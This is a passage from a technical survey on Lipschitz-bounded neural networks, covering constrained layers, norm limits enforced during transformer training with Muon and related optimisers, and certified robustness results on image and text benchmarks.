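In exact arithmetic, this guarantees a bound of 1 at every step. The network contains only ordinary matrices, so gradients don't have to pass through Φ. But rounding errors can build up over many updates, and *LipNeXt* (2026), a vision model with up to billions of parameters, uses a stabilised version of the method. Brau and colleagues know of no such rule that acts directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features.

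### How the layers compare

Prach and colleagues compared seven of these layers in the same convolutional architecture, using MaxMin activations and models with 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. They trained each network for 24 hours on one A100 graphics card. For each combination of layer, model size and dataset, they chose the learning rate and weight decay by a random search of 16 runs.

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at radius 36/255 for the best model size. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs, and Imagenette contains larger ones in ten classes.

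| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |

SOC did best on both CIFAR datasets, but it took about three times as long per epoch as an ordinary convolution. CPL was only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution and did best on Imagenette. The largest LOT model didn't fit in 80 GB of memory. Prach and colleagues therefore recommend CPL in general, SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when the trained network must run fast.

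CPL can shrink its input, yet it beat two of the orthogonal layers, BCOP and Cayley, on all four datasets, so exact orthogonality was not decisive. Prach and colleagues found no sign that vanishing gradients held back the layers that can shrink their inputs. They suggest that it matters more whether a layer has a built-in path for the unchanged input, as CPL, SLL and SOC do. CPL and SLL already contain an activation, but in preliminary tests they worked better when alternated with MaxMin than when used alone.

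The time limit affects the results because slower layers and larger models process fewer training images. This is why the medium-sized model often beat the largest one. Models with the highest certified accuracy at the time were often larger and trained for longer.

Newer code has also made some of these layers faster to train. BCOP was one of the slowest layers to train in this comparison, but Orthogonium's extension of it takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution on ImageNet with batches of 256 images. The library also computes SOC's exponential kernel once per update instead of applying the series to every input. It limits the norm of the skew-symmetric kernel with AOL's rescaling, which reduces the number of terms needed in the series from 6 to 3 or 4. Boissin and colleagues also repeat the rescaling in AOL layers, a procedure closely related to Gram iteration, so that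 the layers shrink their inputs less.

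## Enforcing bounds during transformer training

A transformer keeps a known Lipschitz bound during training only if its weight matrices stay within known norms after every update. How hard this is depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. If each update has a known spectral norm, a small correction after every step is enough.

### Muon and weight decay

Muon keeps a running sum M of a weight matrix's gradients, called the momentum. If M has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon changes the weights by h·UVᵀ, where h is the learning rate. Every nonzero singular value of UVᵀ is 1, so the update has spectral norm h however large the gradients are. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 among the large language models that use Muon.

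Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ch at each step, where c is its strength. If a matrix has norm w, decay lowers this to w(1 − ch), and the update then adds at most h. The norm can therefore grow only until

w = w(1 − ch) + h,

which gives w = 1/c. With c = 0.1, a matrix that starts with norm below 10 never exceeds 10. If it starts above 10, the excess shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ch per step, as *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows. At h = 0.01, the excess halves in about 700 steps.

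Without weight decay, the norm can keep growing. *MuonGS* (2026) gives the example of the loss exp(tr W), where tr W is the sum of the diagonal entries of W. The loss keeps falling as these entries become more negative, so every update is −h times the identity matrix. If W starts at minus the identity and h = 0.01, its norm after 10,000 steps is 101 without weight decay and about 10 with c = 0.1.

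In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which can make the update slightly too large. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) proves that if the update's norm can reach (1 + ε)h, the limit rises to (1 + ε)/c.

AdamW, the usual alternative to Muon, rescales each entry of the update separately, so it doesn't control the spectral norm. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges with weight decay coefficient c and gradients computed on the full dataset, no final weight exceeds 1/c in absolute value. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with c = 0.1, this still allows a spectral norm of 10,000, compared with 10 for Muon.

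### Changing all the singular values at once

Newhouse and colleagues compared weight decay with six other ways to limit a matrix's norm after each update. Several of them use odd polynomials, which change singular values without computing them. If W = UΣVᵀ, then

WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ,

because UᵀU and VᵀV are identity matrices. The matrix W − αWWᵀW therefore has the same singular directions as W, and each singular value σ becomes σ − ασ³. Any polynomial with only odd powers works in the same way. Weight decay is the simplest case, and Muon uses another to move the singular values of its momentum towards 1.

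The *spectral soft cap* applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³. For small σ the cubic terms cancel, which leaves a reduction of only about 3α²σ⁵, so the cap acts mainly on large singular values. To keep the norm at or below a limit σ_max, the program first works out the largest singular value possible after weight decay and an update:

k = σ_max(1 − ch) + h.

It then solves a quartic equation for the smallest α that lowers k to σ_max. Newhouse and colleagues prove that a norm that starts at or below σ_max never exceeds it. α falls with the learning rate, so the cap weakens as the updates shrink.

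The *spectral hard cap* approximates min(σ, σ_max), using the identity

min(σ, σ_max) = ½(σ_max + σ − |σ_max − σ|).

It gets the absolute value from the same orthogonalisation that Muon uses. The approximation doesn't improve as the learning rate falls, so its errors can build up late in training.

Two other methods change only the largest singular value. Spectral weight decay shrinks it by a fixed fraction, and the *spectral hammer* sets it to σ_max.

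In the table, a matrix has singular values 2.1, 2.05 and 0.5 after an update with h = 0.1. The limit on singular values is 2. Weight decay uses c = 0.5, and spectral weight decay removes 5%.

| Constraint | Singular values afterwards | Guarantees a limit with Muon? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.995, 1.948, 0.475 | yes |
| Spectral weight decay | 1.995, 2.05, 0.5 | no |
| Spectral normalisation | 2, 1.952, 0.476 | yes, if the computed norm is accurate |
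| Projection towards orthogonality | 2, 2, 2 | yes, up to approximation error |
| Spectral hammer | 2, 2.05, 0.5 | no |
| Spectral soft cap | 2, 1.961, 0.500 | yes |
| Spectral hard cap | 2, 2, 0.5 | yes, up to approximation error |

The hammer leaves the second singular value above the limit. This is a problem with Muon, which can raise many singular values in one step. AdamW's updates tend to concentrate in a few directions, so the hammer suits AdamW better, but it still doesn't guarantee the bound. Spectral normalisation and projection reset the norm directly, so they work with any optimiser.

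Newhouse and colleagues tested these methods in 2,400 training runs of small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and small transformers on Shakespeare's text. With weight decay or spectral normalisation, Muon reached a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. On CIFAR-10 with Muon, only spectral normalisation and the two caps came within one percentage point of weight decay's accuracy. The hammer let the norm exceed its target.

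A CIFAR-10 network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for one trained with AdamW and weight decay. Both had about 45% accuracy, but the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as adversarial changes to the images grew.

### Calculating a bound for a whole transformer

Newhouse and colleagues then built a transformer whose Lipschitz bound they could calculate from the norms of its weight matrices. It has no normalisation layers, and it uses attention with 1/d scaling, residual connections that take a weighted average, and GELU divided by 1.1289. They measured each token vector by the RMS of its entries and each matrix by the corresponding operator norm.

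The first stage limits the size of the tokens, because the attention bound depends on it. The embeddings have RMS entry at most 1. Suppose the tokens entering a block have RMS entry at most A:

- A feed-forward block has output at most ‖W_in‖‖W_out‖A/1.1289, where W_in and W_out are its two weight matrices.
- An attention block has output at most ‖W_V‖‖W_O‖A/3, because an average of values is never longer than the longest value. The 3 comes from the fixed factor of 1/3 on the output.

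If the residual connection gives the block weight a, the next limit is (1 − a)A plus a times the block's limit.

The second stage finds a Lipschitz bound for each block. For a feed-forward block, this is ‖W_in‖‖W_out‖. For attention, let q, k and v be the largest possible RMS entries of the queries, keys and values. The averaged values then move by at most

max(1, v·max(q, k))

times the sum of the changes in the query, key and value. Multiplying this by ‖W_O‖/3 and by ‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖ gives the bound for the block. If the network has bound L before a block with bound L_B, its bound afterwards is (1 − a)L + aL·L_B.

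The published formula also divides the feed-forward bound by 1.1289, which is a mistake because the rescaled GELU already has Lipschitz constant 1. Correcting it raises the bound by a factor of at most 4.3 over twelve feed-forward blocks, which makes little difference to the largest bounds below.

If every matrix has norm 1, no token's RMS entry exceeds 1, and each block and the whole stack have bound 1 at any depth. If every norm is 16 instead, with 24 residual connections and a = 1/24, the token limit grows by a factor of about 47 per layer and reaches about 10²⁰ after twelve layers. The attention bound is proportional to v·k, and so to the square of the token limit, A². The last attention block alone can therefore multiply the network's bound by about 10⁴⁰.

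### Results on text

A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29 when predicting Shakespeare's text one character at a time. It had about 2 million parameters in three layers and trained for 2,000 steps with Muon. The baseline, a published model with six layers trained for 5,000 steps with AdamW, had a loss of 1.47. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not be carefully tuned, and the two models used different optimisers, so the lower loss may not come from the bound. Their best loss was 1.20, with a bound just above 6. To reach these losses, they had to give each residual layer half the learning rate of the layer after it, and they don't know why.

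A harder test used transformers with 145 million parameters, trained on FineWeb, a large collection of internet text. The baseline was a version of NanoGPT that its developers had tuned for training speed. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly. The last column gives the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Limit on norms | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Lipschitz bound | Largest activation |
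|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT baseline | none | 0.7 | 39.4 | none | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 0.7 | 21.2 | 10 | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 0.7 | 36.5 | 10¹¹⁰ | 292 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 0.7 | 34.8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 71 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 0.7 | 36.2 | 10¹³⁴ | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 2.8 | 39.5 | 10²⁶⁴ | 160 |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted just over half as many tokens correctly as the baseline did. Matching the baseline's accuracy took four times as many training tokens and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

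A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful. It guarantees that the output changes by less than 1 only when the input changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, but the smallest positive float32 number is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

The largest activation was 160, so the model was far from the worst case on this text. The calculation allows for tokens that grow at every layer as fast as the norms permit, and these tokens grew more slowly. This suggests that the bound is very loose, but it doesn't show how large the true Lipschitz constant is, because a function with small outputs can still be very sensitive to its input. For example, sin(1,000,000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches a million. Activations could also be larger on inputs outside this batch.

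The weight limits helped the models train stably without normalisation layers, query-key normalisation or a cap on the logits. The same model diverged without the limits. The comparison with the baseline's 148,480 is less clear because the baseline also used squared ReLU, which can greatly enlarge activations.

The norm limits also hold only if the norms are computed accurately. In the large runs, spectral normalisation used only two rounds of power iteration, and the norms exceeded their targets by about 10%. If every norm were 1.1 instead of 1, the smallest model's Lipschitz bound could be about 1.5 times as high.

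### LipsFormer without weight limits

Luo and colleagues describe LipsFormer as a transformer with a provably bounded Lipschitz constant. LipsFormer divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm at initialization but doesn't limit the norms after that, so the bound can't be chosen before training.

Newhouse and colleagues adapted LipsFormer to the same language task, with ε = 10⁻⁶. It reached 30.1% accuracy with Muon and 22.7% with AdamW. They calculated a bound of about 2 × 10¹²⁹ from the Muon version's trained weights. This bound isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because it uses the Euclidean norm of the whole sequence instead of the largest RMS entry of any token. They also set N in LipsFormer's formula to 128, the number of entries per head, although N stands for the number of tokens. The formula gives an even larger bound for texts of more than 128 tokens.

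### Sparrow's row and spectral limits

The SwiGLU bound depends on the row norm and the spectral norm of the gate and value matrices, and Pethick designed the Sparrow optimiser to control both. These matrices make up 44% of the non-embedding parameters in a standard language model.

For a matrix with m rows and d columns, where m is at least d, Sparrow uses a spectral limit s and a row limit

r = s√(d/m).

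A matrix reaches both the spectral limit s and the row limit r if all its singular values equal s and its rows have equal length, because the squared row lengths and the squared singular values have the same sum. For a square matrix, r = s, so the spectral limit already implies the row limit.

Sparrow first rescales every row of the momentum to the same length, then orthogonalises the result as Muon does and scales it to spectral norm s. Finally, it shortens any row longer than r. Shortening rows can't raise the spectral norm, so the update meets both limits. For attention gates, whose bound needs only a row norm, Sparrow just rescales the rows. It treats other matrices as Muon does.

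The weight-decay argument works in any norm, so with decay of strength c, the weights' row norm would settle at or below r/c and their spectral norm at or below s/c. Projecting the weights after each update can also enforce these limits.

Pethick used projection in a synthetic ten-class task, where a fixed SwiGLU network supplied the labels. At 70% accuracy, the joint limit gave a median certified radius 1.2 times that of Muon with a spectral limit alone. Muon's radius was 1.6 times that of Adam with a limit on each entry. The joint limit's advantage over Muon disappeared when the labeling network used only 8 of the 256 rows in its gate and value matrices.

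In a four-layer language model trained on Shakespeare, Sparrow lowered the validation loss in all ten runs, by 0.013 on average at Muon's learning rate. It reached Muon's final loss in 1,220 steps instead of 1,302, and its updates took no longer to compute. When the attention gate had four times as many rows as columns, using Sparrow for the gate alone lowered the loss by 0.024. But these runs used Sparrow only to choose update directions and didn't project the weights, so the models have no enforced bound.

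### Training on a spectral sphere

Other methods fix each matrix's spectral norm instead of capping it. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, keep it at a chosen value R. Their optimiser chooses the update of a given size that lowers the loss fastest without changing the largest singular value. If u and v are the top singular directions of the weights, it adds a multiple of uvᵀ, found by bisection, to the momentum and orthogonalises the sum. The norm still drifts slightly because the calculation ignores second-order effects, so the optimiser rescales the matrix to norm R at each step.

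Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Their optimiser reached AdamW's final loss in 19% fewer steps than AdamW, and Muon reached it in 12% fewer. But each step of their optimiser took 11% longer than a Muon step, so by these figures Muon reached that loss in slightly less time. A simpler version, MuonSphere, rescales the weights without the bisection and takes only 1% longer per step than Muon. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 56.2%, compared with 56.4% for the full method, 55.3% for Muon and 54.8% for AdamW. The full method also had the lowest loss in an 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and in a model with 200 layers.

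Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, avoids rescaling in most cases by removing the top singular directions of the weights from the momentum before orthogonalising it. The update then leaves the current largest singular value unchanged, so the spectral norm changes only if another singular value overtakes it. This cannot happen if the step is no larger than the gap between the two largest singular values. If these are 1 and 0.99, a step of 0.02 could raise the second to 1.01. Zhao expects the gap to be large enough for matrices up to about 4,096 wide, and adds rescaling for larger ones.

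Fixing or capping a norm doesn't ensure that a model learns well. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) notes that Lipschitz conditions give only upper bounds, so they can't rule out training in which the network's internal features barely change.

### Muon in adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to fool it. Yan and colleagues tested whether Muon's limited updates make adversarial training more effective. Their theorem limits each matrix to norm 1/c, which is 2,000 at their setting of c = 0.0005. Over 34 layers, the product rule would give a bound of about 10¹¹². They describe their result as a property of training, not a tight robustness certificate.

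The table shows accuracy in percent when an attacker uses the more damaging of two attacks, one limited in the maximum norm and the other in the 1-norm. The networks were trained against both attacks, and each figure is from the best checkpoint of its run.

| Network and data | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.9 |
| WideResNet-34-20, CIFAR-10 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 39.2 |
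| Vision transformer (ViT-B), CIFAR-10 | 29.6 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20.2 | 2.5 | 16.2 |

The CIFAR-10 figures also include attacks limited in the Euclidean norm. Muon beat AdamW in every case, but it beat plain gradient descent (SGD) in only two. Its advantage could disappear later in training. On WideResNet-34-20, Muon's accuracy under attack fell from 39.2% at the best checkpoint to 11.1% at the end, while SGD finished at 33.3%. These results cover particular attacks, so they don't guarantee that stronger attacks would fail.

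### Query-key clipping and stable training

Large language models often need control over attention scores even when a Lipschitz bound isn't a goal. The largest score can grow steadily during training with Muon, often almost linearly. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how attention then becomes too concentrated and the gradients spike.

The developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, used *query-key clipping* to prevent this. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) explains the method. After each update, the program takes the largest score S that a head has produced since the previous update and computes

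γ = min(1, τ/S),

where τ is a threshold such as 100. In the simplest case, it multiplies the head's query and key matrices by √γ each, which multiplies every score by γ. If S = 400 and τ = 100, it halves both matrices. In experiments with thresholds of 30 and 100, clipping was unstable at high learning rates. An alternative called QuacK, which sets the learning rates of the query and key matrices from their norms, kept the scores under control.

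Clipping based on observed scores doesn't limit the scores on new inputs or the norms of the weight matrices. A matrix can have a large singular value in a direction that seldom appears in the training tokens, so a different input could still produce a much higher score. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) uses a stricter form that limits the highest score the weights could produce. Neither this nor query-key normalisation gives attention a Lipschitz bound unless the value vectors are also bounded.

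Limiting every weight matrix doesn't by itself bound the whole network either, though it comes closer. Xie and colleagues' models still use RMSNorm, query-key normalisation and SwiGLU, so a whole-network bound would also need limits on the normalisation gains, a bound for each block and a calculation that combines them. With gains of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the 56 normalisation layers before the blocks of their 1.7-billion-parameter model could alone contribute a factor of about 10¹⁴⁰. Xie and colleagues aim for stable training and don't calculate such a bound.

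## What enforced bounds cost and what they certify

A Lipschitz bound of 1 does not by itself lower a classifier's accuracy. Accuracy drops when the network is trained for large certified radii, and also because networks are harder to train under the bound.

### Why the bound alone costs no accuracy

If a classifier's scores g(x) have the Lipschitz bound L, the scores g(x)/L have the bound 1 and rank the classes in the same order. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that the two classifiers therefore give every input the same label. The classifiers have the same accuracy, and the same perturbations fool both.

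In a ReLU network, the same argument works layer by layer. Since ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for positive c, dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm and shrinking the biases to match only divides the scores by the product of the norms. The new network meets the usual constraint of norm 1 per layer, but its margins may be tiny. If the product is 10,000, a margin of 10 becomes 0.001, and the certified radius, which depends on the margin relative to L, is about 0.0007.

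With two classes, the sign of a single score f(x) can give the label. If f has Lipschitz bound 1, the certified radius is |f(x)|. Such a function can have almost any decision boundary. Given a boundary, let f(x) be the distance from x to it, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by δ changes f(x) by at most ‖δ‖, so f has Lipschitz bound 1, and the certified radius is the exact distance to the nearest label change.

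Béthune and colleagues trained a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 to fit a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve. Another network with the same bound reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with randomly assigned labels, so the bound does not stop a network from memorising its training data.

The argument applies only to classification. If the output value itself matters, rescaling changes the answer, and no function with a Lipschitz bound of 1 can match x² over a wide range.

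### How the loss trades accuracy for radius

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, this loss is

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)/T)),

where T is the temperature. (Béthune and colleagues use τ = 1/T.) An unconstrained network that classifies its training data correctly can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the loss approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant grows without limit. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

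A network with a fixed bound can't scale up its scores, so the choice of temperature T matters. At T = 1, an example on the wrong side of the boundary by 0.5 has only 1.6 times as much influence on the gradient as one on the right side by 0.5. At T = 0.05, it has 22,000 times as much. A low temperature therefore makes training correct errors, while a high temperature makes it enlarge margins that are already positive. Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default of T = 1 for the poor accuracy of Lipschitz networks in earlier work.

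At very high temperatures, training maximises the average of y·f(x), as the critic of a Wasserstein GAN does. This can lower accuracy even when the classes don't overlap. Suppose the inputs are numbers and two classes are equally common. Class A has 60% of its examples at 0 and 40% at 2, and class B has 40% at 1 and 60% at 3. The function 0.5 − x, positive for A, achieves the highest possible average, 0.7, but misclassifies a fifth of the examples. A zigzag that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 at the four points classifies every example correctly, but its average is only 0.5.

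The hinge loss, max(0, m − y·f(x)), stops rewarding larger margins once they reach a target m. With several classes, the target for a certified radius ε is √2·L·ε. For L = 1, this is 0.2 at ε = 36/255 and 1.41 at ε = 1. Brau and colleagues describe several related losses:

- One version of cross-entropy subtracts the target from the correct class's score before applying softmax.
- GloRo adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. The input has a certified radius of ε exactly when this class doesn't win.
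- EMMA sets a separate offset for each rival class, so that training concentrates on the rivals that are close.
- BRONet, a convolutional network with orthogonal layers, uses a loss that gives less weight to examples whose margins already exceed the target.

Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network and a well-chosen temperature or margin. Across their settings, higher accuracy came with lower robustness.

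### What bounded networks can approximate

The rescaling argument shows that suitable functions exist. Whether a network built from bounded layers can represent them depends on the layers.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved that GroupSort networks with enough width and depth can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz bound of 1 on a compact set. The theorem requires each row of the first weight matrix to have norm at most 1, and the absolute weights in each row of later matrices to sum to at most 1. An input change of length δ then changes each neuron in the first layer by at most δ, and no later layer increases the largest change in any neuron. Practical networks usually have orthogonal weight matrices instead, and Brau and colleagues note that the theorem does not immediately extend to them.

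Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved a similar result for networks built from the residual layer x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b) described earlier, with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, τ = 2 and b = 0, a layer sorts (x₁, x₂), putting the larger number first. By combining maxima and minima of linear functions, the networks can exactly represent every piecewise linear function with one output and a Lipschitz bound of 1.

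To compare many linear functions, the network must first compute them side by side. A matrix with k rows of length 1 can have norm √k, so the theorem doesn't limit the norm of the initial linear map and requires only that the whole network have a Lipschitz bound of 1. Practical versions limit this map to norm 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Murari and colleagues avoid the problem by using a different design, with explicit limits on all its weights. The network keeps a copy of the input and computes one linear function at a time, so it needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs, but it may need very many layers.

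A tight Lipschitz bound is harder to guarantee for networks with several outputs. If each of m outputs has a bound of 1, the whole vector is only guaranteed a Euclidean bound of √m, as *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) notes for GroupSort networks. For ten class scores, that bound is about 3.16. In Murari and colleagues' result for several outputs, the networks likewise come close to the target function but may exceed its bound.

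Goujon (2026), in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, proved that plain ReLU networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 can approximate any function with a Euclidean Lipschitz bound of 1 on a compact set, for any number of inputs and outputs. Whether they could was unknown until November 2026. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

Goujon's proof uses small rotations instead of maxima and minima. It takes a finite set of sample inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ and moves each pair (xᵢ, 0) to (0, yᵢ) in J steps. Each step is a proximal map (an implicit gradient step on a convex function), which ReLU layers of norm at most 1 can approximate. Proximal maps satisfy a stricter condition than a bound of 1, so each step must also shrink the points by a factor of cos(π/(2J)). The total factor is 0.88 for 10 steps and 0.988 for 100, and it approaches 1 as J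 grows. Since neither the network nor the target function can change quickly between samples, a dense enough set of samples gives a good approximation everywhere.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that norm-limited ReLU networks can't represent |x| exactly, because they can come arbitrarily close to it. This result also depends on the norm. Goujon cites a proof that ReLU networks limited in the maximum norm can't even approximate some functions with a Lipschitz bound of 1.

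Goujon's theorem doesn't limit the width or depth of the network, and it doesn't show that training would find suitable weights. More is known about GroupSort networks. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) shows that norm limits on the layers don't worsen the classical approximation rate for Hölder functions, a standard family that includes Lipschitz functions.

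### Certified accuracy on images

*LipNeXt* outperformed earlier Lipschitz networks on four standard image datasets. Each block multiplies the features at every position by an orthogonal matrix R, moves a sixteenth of the features one position in each of four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ. The block then applies another orthogonal matrix and replaces three quarters of the entries with their absolute values.

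The network uses shifts instead of convolutions because, according to a theorem in the paper, a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Removing the shifts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every feature lowered it from 85.0% to 79.0%, perhaps because the network no longer had enough information about where features came from.

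The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet and with networks built from the AOL and SLL layers described earlier. It gives accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii, in per cent. None of these networks was trained on generated images.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
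| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 236 | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SLL | 1,100 | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 75 | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
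| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

AOL did best on CIFAR-10 at the largest radius but had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. The larger LipNeXt model was more accurate than the smaller one but certified fewer images at the two larger radii.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt had up to 2 billion parameters. The next table shows results for networks trained for a small or large radius. LiResNet is an earlier residual network.

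| Network | Parameters | Unaltered, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Unaltered, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

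The largest model was 16 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images when trained for radius 1 instead of 36/255. At radius 36/255, its certified accuracy was only 0.5 points higher than that of BRONet with generated images, although it had over 20 times as many parameters.

On 400 ImageNet classes, increasing the model's width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers made almost no difference.

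LipNeXt trains quickly because it uses bfloat16. On eight H100 graphics cards, the 1-billion-parameter model took 8.9 minutes per epoch, compared with 10.5 for the much smaller BRONet. But its matrices are only approximately orthogonal between corrections, which happen once per epoch. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its bound therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

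### Generated training data

Extra training images from a diffusion model raise certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. A model twice as large reached 81.7% and 55.8% at those radii. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 92.7%, compared with 98.6% for the unconstrained vision transformer that Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned.

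Data seems to matter more than the choice of layer. When trained with generated images, seven earlier types of Lipschitz network had certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% at a perturbation radius of 36/255. However, Brau and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added only about 5% to certified accuracy.

Theory doesn't give a useful estimate of how much data is enough. Béthune and colleagues bound the complexity of classifiers that have a Lipschitz bound of 1 and abstain when the margin is below m. Their bound doesn't depend on network size, but it contains the factor (3/m)ⁿ, where n is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the bound is far too large to be useful.

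### Comparison with smoothing and adversarial training

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the two leading approaches to certification in the Euclidean norm. Smoothing does better at large radii. Cohen and colleagues used it in 2019 to certify 37% of ImageNet test images at radius 1, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt, a more recent Lipschitz network.

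A Lipschitz network needs one forward pass to certify an image, and its guarantee is deterministic in exact arithmetic. Randomized smoothing needs so many passes that most papers test it on at most 1,000 images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the effect of the noise analytically, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

Adversarially trained models come with no guarantee, but they can resist much larger changes. According to Brau and colleagues, the best result on CIFAR-10 is 74% accuracy under attack, from a model trained on 300 million generated images. That test uses the maximum norm and lets every pixel value change by up to 8/255, which allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, about 12 times 36/255. They estimate that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just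 over 10²¹ for the existing model.

### What the radii cover

The certified radii are small compared with most changes that matter to people. Pixel values usually have 256 levels. A change of length 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by 0.65 of a level, and a change of length 1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image moves each value by 0.66 of a level. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full scale is a change of length 5.5, about 39 times the radius of 36/255.

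A certificate at these radii rules out attacks too small to see. It doesn't cover ordinary changes in lighting or position, or an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign.

Other applications need the Lipschitz bound itself rather than a large radius. Brau and colleagues describe audio software that simulates electronic circuits by repeating a calculation until it converges. If a neural network models part of the circuit, a suitable Lipschitz bound guarantees convergence.

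### Text and transformers

LipsLev certifies text classifiers against a given number of character edits. On AG News, a dataset of news articles, its certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two.

This protects against typing errors, but edit distance is a poor measure of meaning. Changing "now" to "not" takes one edit and can reverse a sentence, while a paraphrase that keeps the meaning can take dozens. A larger certified radius isn't always better, because a classifier whose output stays the same under every single-character edit also gives the same output when the edit changes the right answer.

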